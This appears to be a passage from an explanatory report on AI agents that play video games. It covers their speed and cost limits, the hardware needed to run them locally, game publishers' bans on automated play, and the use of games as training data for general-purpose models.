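An opponent also has to respond in real time, and general-purpose models are still too slow. In a comparison by Luo and colleagues on four sets of games, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 52.1 points when the games waited for each decision, and a much smaller model trained on gameplay averaged 33.9. When the games kept running, GPT-5.6 Sol fell to 17.6 and the smaller model to 29.5. In another test, the newer GPT-6.1 Sol, which took about 19 seconds to respond, scored 1.5 out of 100 in games that didn't wait, while a faster model scored 13.5.

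Price is a separate obstacle. At list prices, GPT-6 Astra's run through Portal costs more than $250 per hour of actual play, several times the price of a new game. Developers can reduce this cost by using the expensive model rarely. *JEV-Star* (2026) does this in StarCraft II, where a fast component called JEV chooses the frequent actions and GPT-6 occasionally supplies a plan.

Running the agent on the player's own computer avoids the fee but limits the size of the model. Lumine 2 needs an RTX 5090, one of the most powerful consumer graphics cards. Ally has to fit alongside the game on a card with 8 gigabytes of memory, because KRAFTON wants ordinary players to use it. A general agent that needs such a powerful card as the RTX 5090 can't yet be a standard feature of a popular game.

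Another problem is that publishers of online games treat unauthorised automatic play as cheating. Blizzard, the publisher of World of Warcraft, has long banned programs that play for the user, and fought the maker of one, Glider, in court. Lumine 2 played World of Warcraft as research, but a player who used it to gather gold overnight would be doing what the ban is meant to prevent.

Agents like this could be hard to catch, because they learn from human play and use the same keyboard and mouse controls as people. Detecting cheats requires recordings of honest play for comparison. *Cheating in Multiplayer Online Games* (2026) recorded team matches among six to eight volunteers with a wide range of experience. If capable agents become common, publishers will have a reason to oppose general game agents they don't control, even while they buy agents for their own games. Google DeepMind has avoided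 this conflict so far by starting on an offline copy of EVE Online.

### Games as a training ground for general-purpose models

The evidence for all three premises is also consistent with pressure towards general-purpose models, with games as only one place to train and test them. SIMA 2 is a Gemini model with extra training. Buddy runs on whichever language model is best or cheapest that month. General Intuition sells skills learned from games to companies that make robots. Studios also use the same models for work other than playing games. Luo and colleagues report that the developer Playco used GPT-6 Astra to build three playable prototypes, and that Claude Fable 5.2 wrote the first version of a shooting game in about eight hours from a single prompt.

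Games are useful for training these models because a program can check the results. In Game2Player, one agent adapted web games into 568 checked environments while other agents tried to play them. Luo and colleagues report that training on 307 hours of this play raised a nine-billion-parameter model's average progress on the independent GameWorld benchmark from 30.0% to 53.1%. Operating a browser game has a lot in common with operating other web pages, a skill companies will pay for.

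On this explanation, the argument's conclusion is partly true, but demand from the games industry has little to do with it. General-purpose models accept arbitrary goals because people want to ask them for all kinds of things, mostly at work, and an agent built on one inherits this ability whether or not any player needs it.

Lumine 2 and miHoYo's GameScaling models were trained specifically to play games, and no general-purpose model can yet replace them in fast combat. SIMA 2's lower scores in mathematics and coding also give companies that sell general models a reason to leave out game training. If that loss is hard to avoid, dedicated game agents could remain in use for years alongside general models that are better at nearly everything else.

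General Intuition's next steps may help to separate the two explanations. The company has started Nerve, a platform that pays people to perform tasks in games, in simulations with remotely operated machines, and in the real world. If robotics customers come to prefer the recordings from real machines, games were a temporary substitute for data that nobody had collected yet. If customers keep paying for Medal's clips when the other data is plentiful, these models learned something from games that is hard to learn elsewhere.
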